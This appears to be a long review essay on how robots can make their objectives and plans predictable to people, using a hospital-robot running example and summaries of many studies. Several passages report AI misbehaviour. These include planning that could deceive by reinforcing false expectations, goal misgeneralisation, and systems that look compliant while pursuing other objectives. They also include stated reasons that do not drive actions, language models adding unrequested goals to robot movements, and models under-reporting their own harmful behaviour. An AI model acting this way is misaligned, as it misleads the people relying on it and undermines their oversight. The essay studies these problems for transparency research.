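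In the first experiment, 22 students played the robot. Each explained 12 routes to a teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's outdated map. The researchers asked 12 of the students to show that each route would work and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten got the same instructions but were also asked to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. The first group may have left so little out because the maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit.

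The students agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes. Some compared the cost of the route with that of a particular alternative, and a few left out facts that a teammate could work out by watching. For example, a commander who sees the robot get through a passage doesn't need to be told that it is clear.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw a route on the outdated map and judged whether it was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues report that people who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly gave the right answer. They usually answered correctly even when the explanation showed only that the route would work. Most participants found the explanations helpful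 and easy to understand.

These results show that people can use map corrections to evaluate a route they are shown, but participants did not have to predict the robot's next route. The corrections were also unusually easy to understand, since each one only opened or closed a passage on a map.

### Doing what the user expects

A robot that behaves explicably leaves the user's model alone and changes its plan instead. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, have the robot choose the plan π with the lowest value of

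c(π) + δ(π, πᵁ)

where c(π) is what the plan costs the robot, πᵁ is the plan the user expects, and δ measures how far apart the two plans are.

With six people in A, the nurse expects the robot to take B. Because of the slow door, B takes 90 seconds and A takes 70, but B's distance from the expected plan is zero. If the robot adds a 15-second penalty for surprising the nurse, A totals 85 seconds, so the robot takes A and surprises her. If the penalty is 25 seconds, A totals 95 and the robot takes B. With nine people in A, B takes only 5 seconds longer than A, so the robot takes B even with the 15-second penalty.

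To find a realistic δ, Kulkarni and colleagues compared plans by the number of actions they share, by which actions make later ones possible, and by the situation after each step. People then marked each action in a set of plans as expected or not, and a program learned to predict these judgements from the three measures. Using several measures helps because each can miss something. For example, a car that signals after changing lanes takes the same actions as one that signals first, so counting shared actions doesn't distinguish them.

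Twenty people with driving licences provided the judgements for a simulated self-driving car. Ten people then rated new plans for 13 driving problems. In all 13, they found more of the actions explicable when the car had planned to meet expectations. In seven of these, the plan was suboptimal.

The researchers also tested a Fetch robot that delivers drinks and electronic devices. Its most efficient plan was to carry both on one tray, where the cup might tip over and spill. The plans designed to meet expectations were all less efficient because they used separate trips, but nine people rated them as more explicable. These people may simply have preferred a robot that keeps coffee away from electronics, whatever they expected it to do.

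The robot can't always conform to the user's expectations, for example if the user expects it to climb a ladder and it can't. Conforming may also keep a false belief alive. A nurse who sees the robot enter B when there are six people in A has no reason to suspect a delay. Kulkarni and colleagues mention that such methods could, in an extreme case, be used to deceive people by reinforcing their wrong expectations.

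The behaviour can mislead even people who have the facts right. A nurse who knows about the door sees the robot accept a cost of 90 to avoid six people. Unless she knows the robot is trying to meet her colleagues' expectations, she will conclude that w is at least 8.3.

### Choosing a plan and an explanation together

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) gave the example, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, of a robot that can perform complex new manoeuvres after a software update. Showing them all at once might alarm its user. The robot could instead explain a few of them and otherwise keep to its old behaviour for a while.

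Their program chooses a plan π and an explanation E together, to minimise

|E| + α × (C(π, Mᴿ) − C\*(Mᴿ))

where |E| is the number of corrections and α is the number of corrections that the robot would make to save one unit of cost. The plan must work in the robot's model and be optimal in the user's model after the corrections.

With six people in A, the robot can explain the door, which scores 1, or take B without saying anything, which scores 20α. It explains if α is above 0.05. With nine people in A, taking B scores only 5α, so the robot explains if α is above 0.2. A robot with α = 0.1 would explain the door when six people are in A and take B when there are nine. This comparison covers only one trip. A nurse who remembers the explanation can use it on every later trip, but the robot loses the extra seconds each time it conforms.

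In the search-and-rescue setting, combining the two methods allows plans that neither allows alone. In one case, rubble blocks the route the commander expects, so the robot can't meet expectations without explaining something. It can take a newly opened passage, which is fastest but requires three corrections to the commander's map. Or it can clear the rubble from another corridor, which takes longer but requires only one correction, that the expected route is blocked.

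The 27 commanders in the 2018 study saw plans of all these kinds. The table gives averages, with costs from the robot's point of view:

| Type of plan | Cost to the robot | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot, with a minimal explanation | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Best on the commander's map | 16 | None |

People asked for an explanation about as often when the robot offered a compromise plan as when it offered its own best plan, since both looked wrong on their map. They asked much less often when the plan was the best one on their map, but still about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these remaining requests to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of checking a route. So users may not recognise a plan as optimal even when it is optimal in their own model.

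*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats each explanation as an action in the plan, with its own cost. The robot's ordinary actions can then also serve as explanations if the user is watching. In the paper's version of the rescue mission, most actions cost 10. When a message costs 1, the robot sends two messages and takes its best route. When a message costs 100, it sends one and goes through a door that the commander believed was locked, which it doesn't have to explain because the commander sees the door open.

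The hospital robot could do something similar by taking B once while a nurse walks beside it. With six people in A, this would take 20 seconds longer, and she would see the wait for herself. She would still have to realise that the robot waits there every time.

### When the robot doesn't know what the user believes

All these methods require the robot to know the user's model, which is a serious weakness. Chakraborti and colleagues' 2017 method for finding explanations assumes the robot has this model in the same format as its own, and in the 2018 experiments the researchers knew both maps. Kulkarni and colleagues built their model of drivers' expectations from the majority's answers to eight questions. They left out two questions on which people disagreed, including whether a car should signal when it drifts from the centre of its lane. A car that follows this model can still surprise many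 passengers.

Some of the robot's mistakes about the user's model do more harm than others. If the robot wrongly assumes that a nurse doesn't know about the door, it tells her something she already knows, but if it wrongly assumes that she does know, it doesn't explain and she goes to the wrong corridor.

One solution is to find an explanation that works for every model the user might have. Suppose some nurses don't know about the door, while others know about it but think a wet floor in A still slows the robot by 30 seconds, when the floor has actually dried. With six people in A, the second group puts A at 100 and B at 90. Both groups expect the robot to choose B, for different reasons. The robot can tell everyone, "The door in B delays me by 30 seconds, and the floor in A is dry." Each nurse needs only half of this. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti and colleagues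 note that their search can often handle such cases by marking which parts of the user's model are uncertain. But the more uncertainty the robot allows for, the longer its explanation may become, until it includes everything the robot knows.

It may be quicker for the robot to ask the user, "Did you know that the door in B delays me?" Chakraborti and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a robot could refine its estimate of the user's model through dialogue. In a paper on assistive robots, Besch and colleagues describe later work by Dung and Son that used rules to infer the user's model from such a dialogue.

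*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* by Besch, Mai and colleagues (January 2026) describes a system that waits for the user to ask a question. It controls a robot arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", the question reveals part of the user's model, because the user evidently thinks that the robot knows about a greenish cup and can grasp it.

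A language model picks out the action and the object from the question, then compares them with the robot's records in this order:

- If the object isn't in the robot's database, the robot explains that it doesn't know such objects.
- If the robot can already perform the action, it says so.
- If the robot knows the type of object but hasn't located one nearby, it explains that it can't see one.
- If the action has an unmet condition, the robot names it. For example, it must be holding the thermos before it can pour from it.

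If none of these applies, the robot says that it hasn't learned the action.

The user can then disagree. If the robot's model has the microwave closed, the user can reply, "But the microwave is open!", and the program corrects the model. If the robot has failed to detect an object, a second step checks the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. The earlier methods treat the robot's model as correct and change only the user's, while this one can correct either model. That would also help a nurse whose robot still avoids scaffolding that workers have taken down.

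Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 situations, each run three times:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Explain that an object is missing from the robot's view | 100% |
| Explain an unmet condition | 78.8% |
| Suggest how to recover when the robot has missed an object | 78.1% |

A vision-language model that saw the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three. Many of the system's mistakes came from odd names in those records. For example, the name for a kitchen cabinet was "ikea_bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes interpreted this as an Ikea bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual terms raised accuracy on unmet conditions to 92.4%.

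One of the researchers and a language model each judged the answers, and the percentages are averages of their verdicts. The two agreed closely, but the model was judging its own answers. Besch and colleagues also demonstrated the system on the real robot. It answered every question correctly, but the experimenters asked the questions themselves. They have yet to test whether users find the explanations helpful.

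The system explains why the robot can't do something, but not yet why one plan is better than another, so it couldn't tell a nurse why the robot prefers corridor A. It also depends on the user noticing a problem. A nurse who is sure the robot will take B won't ask about it until she has waited at the wrong end of the corridor. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends model reconciliation to cases where there is no plan.

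### Changing the surroundings

Sometimes it is easier to change the surroundings than the robot's plans or people's beliefs. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, describe a robot waiter that can't pass between two tables. Customers expect it to take this direct route and are surprised when it goes around. Two barriers between the tables would show that the gap is closed, so customers would expect the longer route the robot already takes.

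The barriers cost money once, while the surprises recur. The researchers' program looks for the set of changes that minimises a weighted sum of three things: the surprise that remains, the cost of the changes, and the cost of the robot's plans over all its trips. It also assumes that people gradually stop minding. If each surprise counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, T surprises count as much as

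(1 − 0.9ᵀ) ÷ (1 − 0.9)

first-time surprises. Ten of them therefore count as about 6.5. In the restaurant, the program added no barriers when the robot would serve each customer once, but it added them when the robot would serve each customer up to ten times.

In simulations of three standard planning domains, the chosen changes reduced a measure of surprise by between 29% and 85%. In two of the domains, they also made the robot's plans take about 8% to 15% more effort to carry out. One change, for example, required a driver to get out of a truck before anyone could load or unload it. Over 50 rounds, the effort of this extra step outweighed the benefit, so the program made no changes.

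Kulkarni and colleagues assume they know the users' model, so their environment design still depends on knowing it. They also acknowledge that some of the changes in their simulations would in practice mean telling people about a new rule. A sign on the fire door that says "Robots wait 30 seconds here" would be both a change to the building and an explanation.

For some tasks, people care about the result and not how the robot achieves it. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, give the example of someone who asks a greenhouse robot to water the plants, expecting it to use a watering can and not knowing that it can use a hose. The robot sprays water over the heat lamps, which shatter and start a fire. Removing the hose beforehand would have prevented the fire with no need for an explanation.

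Sikes and colleagues define goal state divergence as the set of facts that are true in either the end state the user expects or the one the robot produces, but not both. Here it would include the broken lamps. Even if designers know the user's model, they may not know which of several plans the user has in mind. Sikes and colleagues therefore calculate the largest and smallest differences possible between the results of a plan from the user's model and a plan from the robot's, then look for the cheapest changes that bring both numbers below chosen limits. If the largest possible difference is zero, the robot will produce the end state the user expects.

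This approach is cautious, because the largest difference may come from a plan that nobody would expect, and the resulting changes may be more extensive than necessary. The measure also doesn't capture the nurse's problem with the fire door, since the medicines reach the ward whichever corridor the robot takes. Sikes and colleagues point out that designers can add facts about what happened along the way, such as "the robot used corridor B".

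### Meeting goals that users leave unsaid

The robot can also try to give users what they want without correcting their beliefs. Suppose a ward manager asks for medicines from the pharmacy. She thinks every route passes the nurses' station, where someone checks deliveries, so she doesn't mention the station. The robot knows a route that avoids it. The station is a bottleneck only in her model, and passing it may be a goal she didn't state.

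Tulli and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of the tourist and the metro, don't require the robot to know the user's exact model. Their program starts with a set of models the user might have and finds the bottlenecks in each. To test whether a place is a bottleneck, it sets a penalty for going there that is larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best policy still earns a positive total, there is a way around the place, so it isn't a bottleneck. The set of models can even be infinite, because the test depends only on which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, which leaves a finite number of cases.

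The program then looks for a policy that visits all the bottlenecks on the way to the goal. If there is one, the robot can follow it without asking anything. Otherwise, the robot first asks about the bottlenecks it can't visit on the way to the goal, such as "I can't get to the nurses' station today. Is that a problem?" Tulli and colleagues prove that starting with these questions minimizes the expected number of questions. The proof assumes that asking any question is far worse than taking a longer route, and that users always answer correctly.

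In simulated mazes with 64 squares, the robot needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 when it asked about every bottleneck. In a layout with four rooms, both methods needed 3.2. The preparation took about five minutes even for these small worlds.

The researchers also asked 54 people to choose between two versions of a robot, which was a tour guide or an office assistant depending on the group. One version asked about every possible location or action, which meant 22 questions for the tour and five for the office. The other asked a single question about a bottleneck, and 37 participants preferred it (p = 0.009). This is good evidence that people dislike long questionnaires, but the comparison didn't measure how well they could predict either robot.

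### Costs and later predictions

The remedies differ most in how they prepare the nurse for something new. Suppose corridor A closes for cleaning, and the robot can use either B or an empty basement route that takes 80 seconds. The nurse knows how long the basement route takes, but has otherwise been told only what each remedy involves.

| Remedy | Cost | Nurse's prediction | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
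| Explain the door | One sentence per nurse | Basement | Basement |
| Take B when nurses expect it | 5 to 25 extra seconds per trip with five to nine people in A | B | B, if it spends 10 extra seconds to conform |
| Fit a sensor that opens the door before the robot arrives | One installation | B | B |
| Ask which stops matter | Perhaps a few questions per task | B | Basement |

The explanation gives the nurse a fact she can combine with the objective to predict the robot's choice on routes it has never taken. She may also suspect that other fire doors delay it. With the sensor, she makes the right prediction without learning anything, because the building now works the way she thought it did. If the robot conforms to her expectations, her predictions are right only as long as it can keep doing so. Asking about stops helps the robot do what she wants, but she still can't predict its route.

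These predictions assume that the nurse reasons perfectly, and none of the experiments with people tested them. Participants evaluated finished routes, labelled individual actions or chose between robots. A simple extension of the rescue game could test the predictions by giving commanders an explanation for one route and asking them to draw the next.

The best choice also depends on who needs to predict the robot. Explaining the door to ten permanent nurses takes a few minutes at most, but new agency nurses and visitors keep arriving, so a sensor or a sign is more practical for them. Conforming makes more sense for brief encounters, or where communication is difficult, as it may be in a collapsed building. On a busy ward, however, the delays soon add up. If conforming adds 20 seconds to each trip, 180 trips past six people would take the robot an extra hour.

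## When the stated objective is not what the robot optimises

So far, the hospital robot has actually planned with w = 5, so the nurses could rely on that number and the manufacturer only had to copy it into the manual. But many newer robots learn their behaviour from examples or by trial and error, and their makers may not know what objective that behaviour serves, or whether it serves one at all.

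### How a stated objective can be false

Suppose the robot learns w from a porter who steers it around for a morning. The ward manager wants w to be 5, but the porter is in a hurry and takes corridor A past six people, so the program learns a value of 2. If the manual lists the manager's value, a nurse will expect the robot to take corridor B when there are six people in A. The robot takes A, because its total is only 52 with w at 2. The robot consistently pursues an objective other than the one in the manual. An engineer could fix this by printing the learned value instead.

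A second robot might learn by trial and error, with a reward in which w is 5. The reward scores a neural network's attempts, and training adjusts the network until it scores well. The trained network then chooses actions without using the reward. Suppose that during training, corridor A was always crowded in the afternoons and nearly empty in the mornings. A network that chose its route by the time of day would score as well as one that weighed people against seconds, but it would still avoid corridor A on a quiet afternoon. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. Telling the nurses "We trained it with w = 5" would be true, but it would mislead them about what the robot does on such an afternoon.

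| Robot | Six people in A at 3 p.m. | Nobody in A at 3 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with w = 5 | B | A |
| Plans with w = 2, learned from the porter | A | A |
| Trained with w = 5, but goes by the clock | B | B |

Good results in ordinary use don't prove that a robot is optimising its stated objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that systems with the wrong internal objective may still appear competent and compliant, because behaving well can be useful to them.

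A robot that learned by imitation may have no objective to state. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method for vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Training makes the demonstrated movements as probable as possible. It doesn't require the network to represent seconds, people or a trade-off between them. The hospital could still look for the value of w that best fits the robot's behaviour, and might tell the nurses, "On 90 of 100 test trips, it acted as if w were 5." This would be honest and useful, but it only summarises those trips, so the nurses would have less reason to expect the same trade-off after a renovation.

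### Admitting uncertainty about a weight

To be truthful about its objective, a robot that learns from demonstrations must sometimes say that it doesn't know a weight. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a robot arm learns to carry a coffee cup across a table. People who demonstrate the task may concentrate on keeping the cup upright, so its distance from a nearby laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or just weren't thinking about it.

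To find such features, a language model first removes those that wouldn't matter to most people, such as the distance to a fork. The program then measures how much each remaining feature varies, and compares this with how much it varies for simulated demonstrators who either controlled or ignored it. It uses Bayes' rule to infer which features people most probably neglected. The robot names these features, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. It uses the new demonstrations mainly to learn about the features it named, and the original ones to learn about everything else.

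In simulations with one neglected feature out of four, this method recovered the intended reward better than asking about random features did. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm by guiding it with their hands. They knew from the start that it should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and from people. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions. The researchers measured how much these improved the movements that the learned reward would select, on a scale that runs from the worst available movement (0) to the best (1):

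| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Average change |
|---|---|
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |
| Performed the task as it currently understood it | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but this depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. It used them mainly to learn about one feature only when it had named that feature, because otherwise it had no grounds to assume what people were concentrating on. When it treated all demonstrations alike, those given after it named the feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When it used demonstrations mainly to learn about one feature in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the robot knowing what its teachers were attending to. The researchers also made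 sure that the robot always named the right feature, which it might not do in practice.

After watching the robot's current behaviour, people often misidentified the feature it was unsure about. Those who heard the explanation overwhelmingly said they had emphasised the right one. Even so, five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who liked watching said it gave them a concrete path to correct. Average workload was slightly lower with the explanation than in the other conditions, but the difference was not significant.

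The experiment measured how well people taught the robot and did not ask them to predict its behaviour. Still, a nurse who hears "I'm not sure how much to avoid people" knows not to rely on a specific value of w.

A robot's questions can also give people the wrong idea of what it has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn about height as fast as possible, it may ask people to choose between a low path that stacks the dishes and a high one that doesn't. People will then think the robot is unsure about stacking too. A better question shows two paths that both end with stacked dishes. In simulations and user studies, robots that took people's impressions into account when choosing questions conveyed what they had learned, and they learned as quickly as robots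 that didn't.

### Reasons that don't produce the action

A robot that contains a language model can state its reasons before it moves. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways such a robot can depart from what people want. Its reasoning may be wrong, as when it considers how to cut a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. Its reasoning may be fine but its action bad, as when it picks up a bag of chips so forcefully that it crushes them. Or its stated reasoning may not match its action, as when it gives a sensible plan and then does something else, or does the right thing for reasons other than those it gave. Sinha and colleagues point out that such mismatches make failures hard to anticipate. Their position paper reports no measurements, but others have measured the problem.

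The robot model that Wu and colleagues trained writes a short plan before it moves. On simulated tasks like those in its training data, the plans were always right, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. For example, the robot might announce that it will pick up the soup, then grasp the cream cheese. To prevent this, the researchers had the model propose several movements, simulated each one, and used a vision-language model to pick the movement whose result best matched the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. On tasks that combined learned skills in new ways, the method did up to 15% better than earlier ones. It makes the robot's announcements more accurate by changing its movements, but it requires a simulator that predicts their results well.

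A robot's stated reason can match its action without being the cause of it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes and explains that a fallen tree is blocking its lane. If the tree is the real reason, the car should stay in its lane when the tree isn't there.

One study tested a driving model called Alpamayo on 200 scenes, comparing the versions from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The later version often predicted a path closer to the expert driver's even when its reasoning was no better or was worse, so better driving is weak evidence that a car's explanations are true.

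Foutter and colleagues then trained a model with a critic that checks each link in the chain from the scene to the description, the justification, the manoeuvre and the path. It scored 4% higher on their measure of faithfulness than a model trained to match its actions to its words, and 18% higher than one trained only to reduce driving errors. In edited scenes, it was 1.6 times as responsive to the changes as a leading existing model. But they point out that passing every check doesn't prove that the stated reasons determined the path. A network could choose its path in some other way and produce a consistent explanation alongside it.

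The fallen-tree test would also work in the hospital. If the robot takes B at 3 p.m. and explains that it is avoiding the six people in A, the nurses can clear A and send it again. A robot that weighs people against travel time will switch to A, but one that chooses by the time of day will still take B.

### Goals that a language model adds

In many commercial robots, a large language model interprets what people say and a smaller system turns its output into movements. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, a different group from the one that studied the merging car, ran 133,400 tests on four such robots. They looked for cases in which a robot moved although nobody had asked it to, and sorted them by where the user's intention got lost:

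| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The language model understood the user, but the smaller system misread its output | 78 |
| The language model misread the user | 70 |
| The language model understood the words but added a goal that nobody had stated | 1,240 |

In one case of the first kind, a user asked for code that contained the name of a movement. The language model correctly treated the name as text, but the smaller system recognised it and made the robot throw a punch. The last kind accounts for 89% of the cases. For example, someone mentions a street, and the language model infers that they want to go there and sends the robot there.

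When the language model adds a goal, the smaller system usually carries it out correctly, so a screen showing the language model's plan would have predicted the robot's movement, while a general statement of the robot's aims, such as "I do what you ask", would not have. In the 78 cases where the smaller system misread the language model's output, the displayed plan would also have been wrong about the movement.

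The counts don't measure how often this happens in ordinary conversation, because the researchers were searching for failures. Of the 1,240 cases, 576 came from set-ups in which the researchers had themselves connected a Google model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to two of the robots. The results also varied with the robot's personality setting. One robot, with the same 19 possible actions in both settings, produced no cases as "Ella" and 140 as "Alien". A description of a robot's aims may therefore be accurate under one setting and wrong under another.

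### Asking a system about its own goals

Asking a robot what it is trying to do may not give users a reliable answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well 12 language models could predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would give up a correct answer under pressure. Across nine sets of tests, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour about as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (0.35). The models also reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Training models on records of their own behaviour helped only narrowly, and it changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict.

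Freedman and Toni (*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, 2026) came closer to asking about weights. They had language models choose between two options, such as two drugs that differed in safety and efficacy, and name the attribute that mattered most. A weighted sum of the attributes, fitted to earlier choices, predicted 80.4% of new ones, so the models' choices followed fairly stable trade-offs. But the attribute they named matched the most influential one in the weighted sum only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the weighted sum, which is a reconstruction of how the models chose.

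Other studies have found gaps between what language models state and what they do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes. Their choices fitted consistent rankings that predicted 94.4% of further choices, but the paper reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict the results of games they played. The predictions were most consistently off for the models' own payoffs. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the size of such gaps depends partly on how researchers ask. There is also some evidence that models' statements can match their behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had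 learned to misbehave through further training described harmful goals when asked, including world domination. A model's account of itself may therefore reflect a drastic change in its behaviour but still be a poor guide to finer trade-offs.

### Competence as well as aims

Even a true objective lets a user predict only what the robot will try to do, and the earlier calculations left out the chance that it fails. If a nurse is 95% sure that the robot will try to go through the fire door, and it succeeds four times out of five, the chance that it gets through is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. One of the robots that Huang and colleagues tested in 2026 did not even move in response to 855 of 1,783 commands because it was in the wrong state, such as sitting when the command was to walk.

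Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied what helps people judge a robot's competence. Robot foundation models are general-purpose networks that control robots in many different tasks, including some they have never attempted. The researchers recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each participant considered 16 household tasks, such as moving a carrot from a sink to a plate, with different combinations of four kinds of information:

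- the robot's estimated success rate
- the way it would most probably fail
- its past success rate on a similar task
- a past failure on a similar task

Participants rated their confidence that the robot would succeed, then watched a video of an attempt. The researchers picked a success or a failure at random, in proportion to the robot's real success rate.

Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average, so someone who always predicted success would have done at least as well. The scoring may partly explain the low accuracy, since the researchers inferred predictions from confidence ratings and counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure. The "estimates" were also the robots' real success rates, and a robot that had to estimate its own chances would probably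 be less accurate.

People may also have been too confident. When they were most confident of success, the estimates they had seen averaged only about 76%, which means the robot would fail about one time in four.

Descriptions of failures didn't significantly improve the predictions, yet most participants found them useful. This makes sense, because people learn less from them about whether a robot will fail than about what happens if it does. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers routinely publish both common and worst-case failures. In the hospital, the nurses could learn that the robot will take up to five seconds longer for each person it avoids, that it gets through the fire door four times out of five, and that it stops in front of the door when it fails. The first fact helps them predict which corridor it will take. The other two give them a reason not to leave a patient's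 bed waiting behind the robot.
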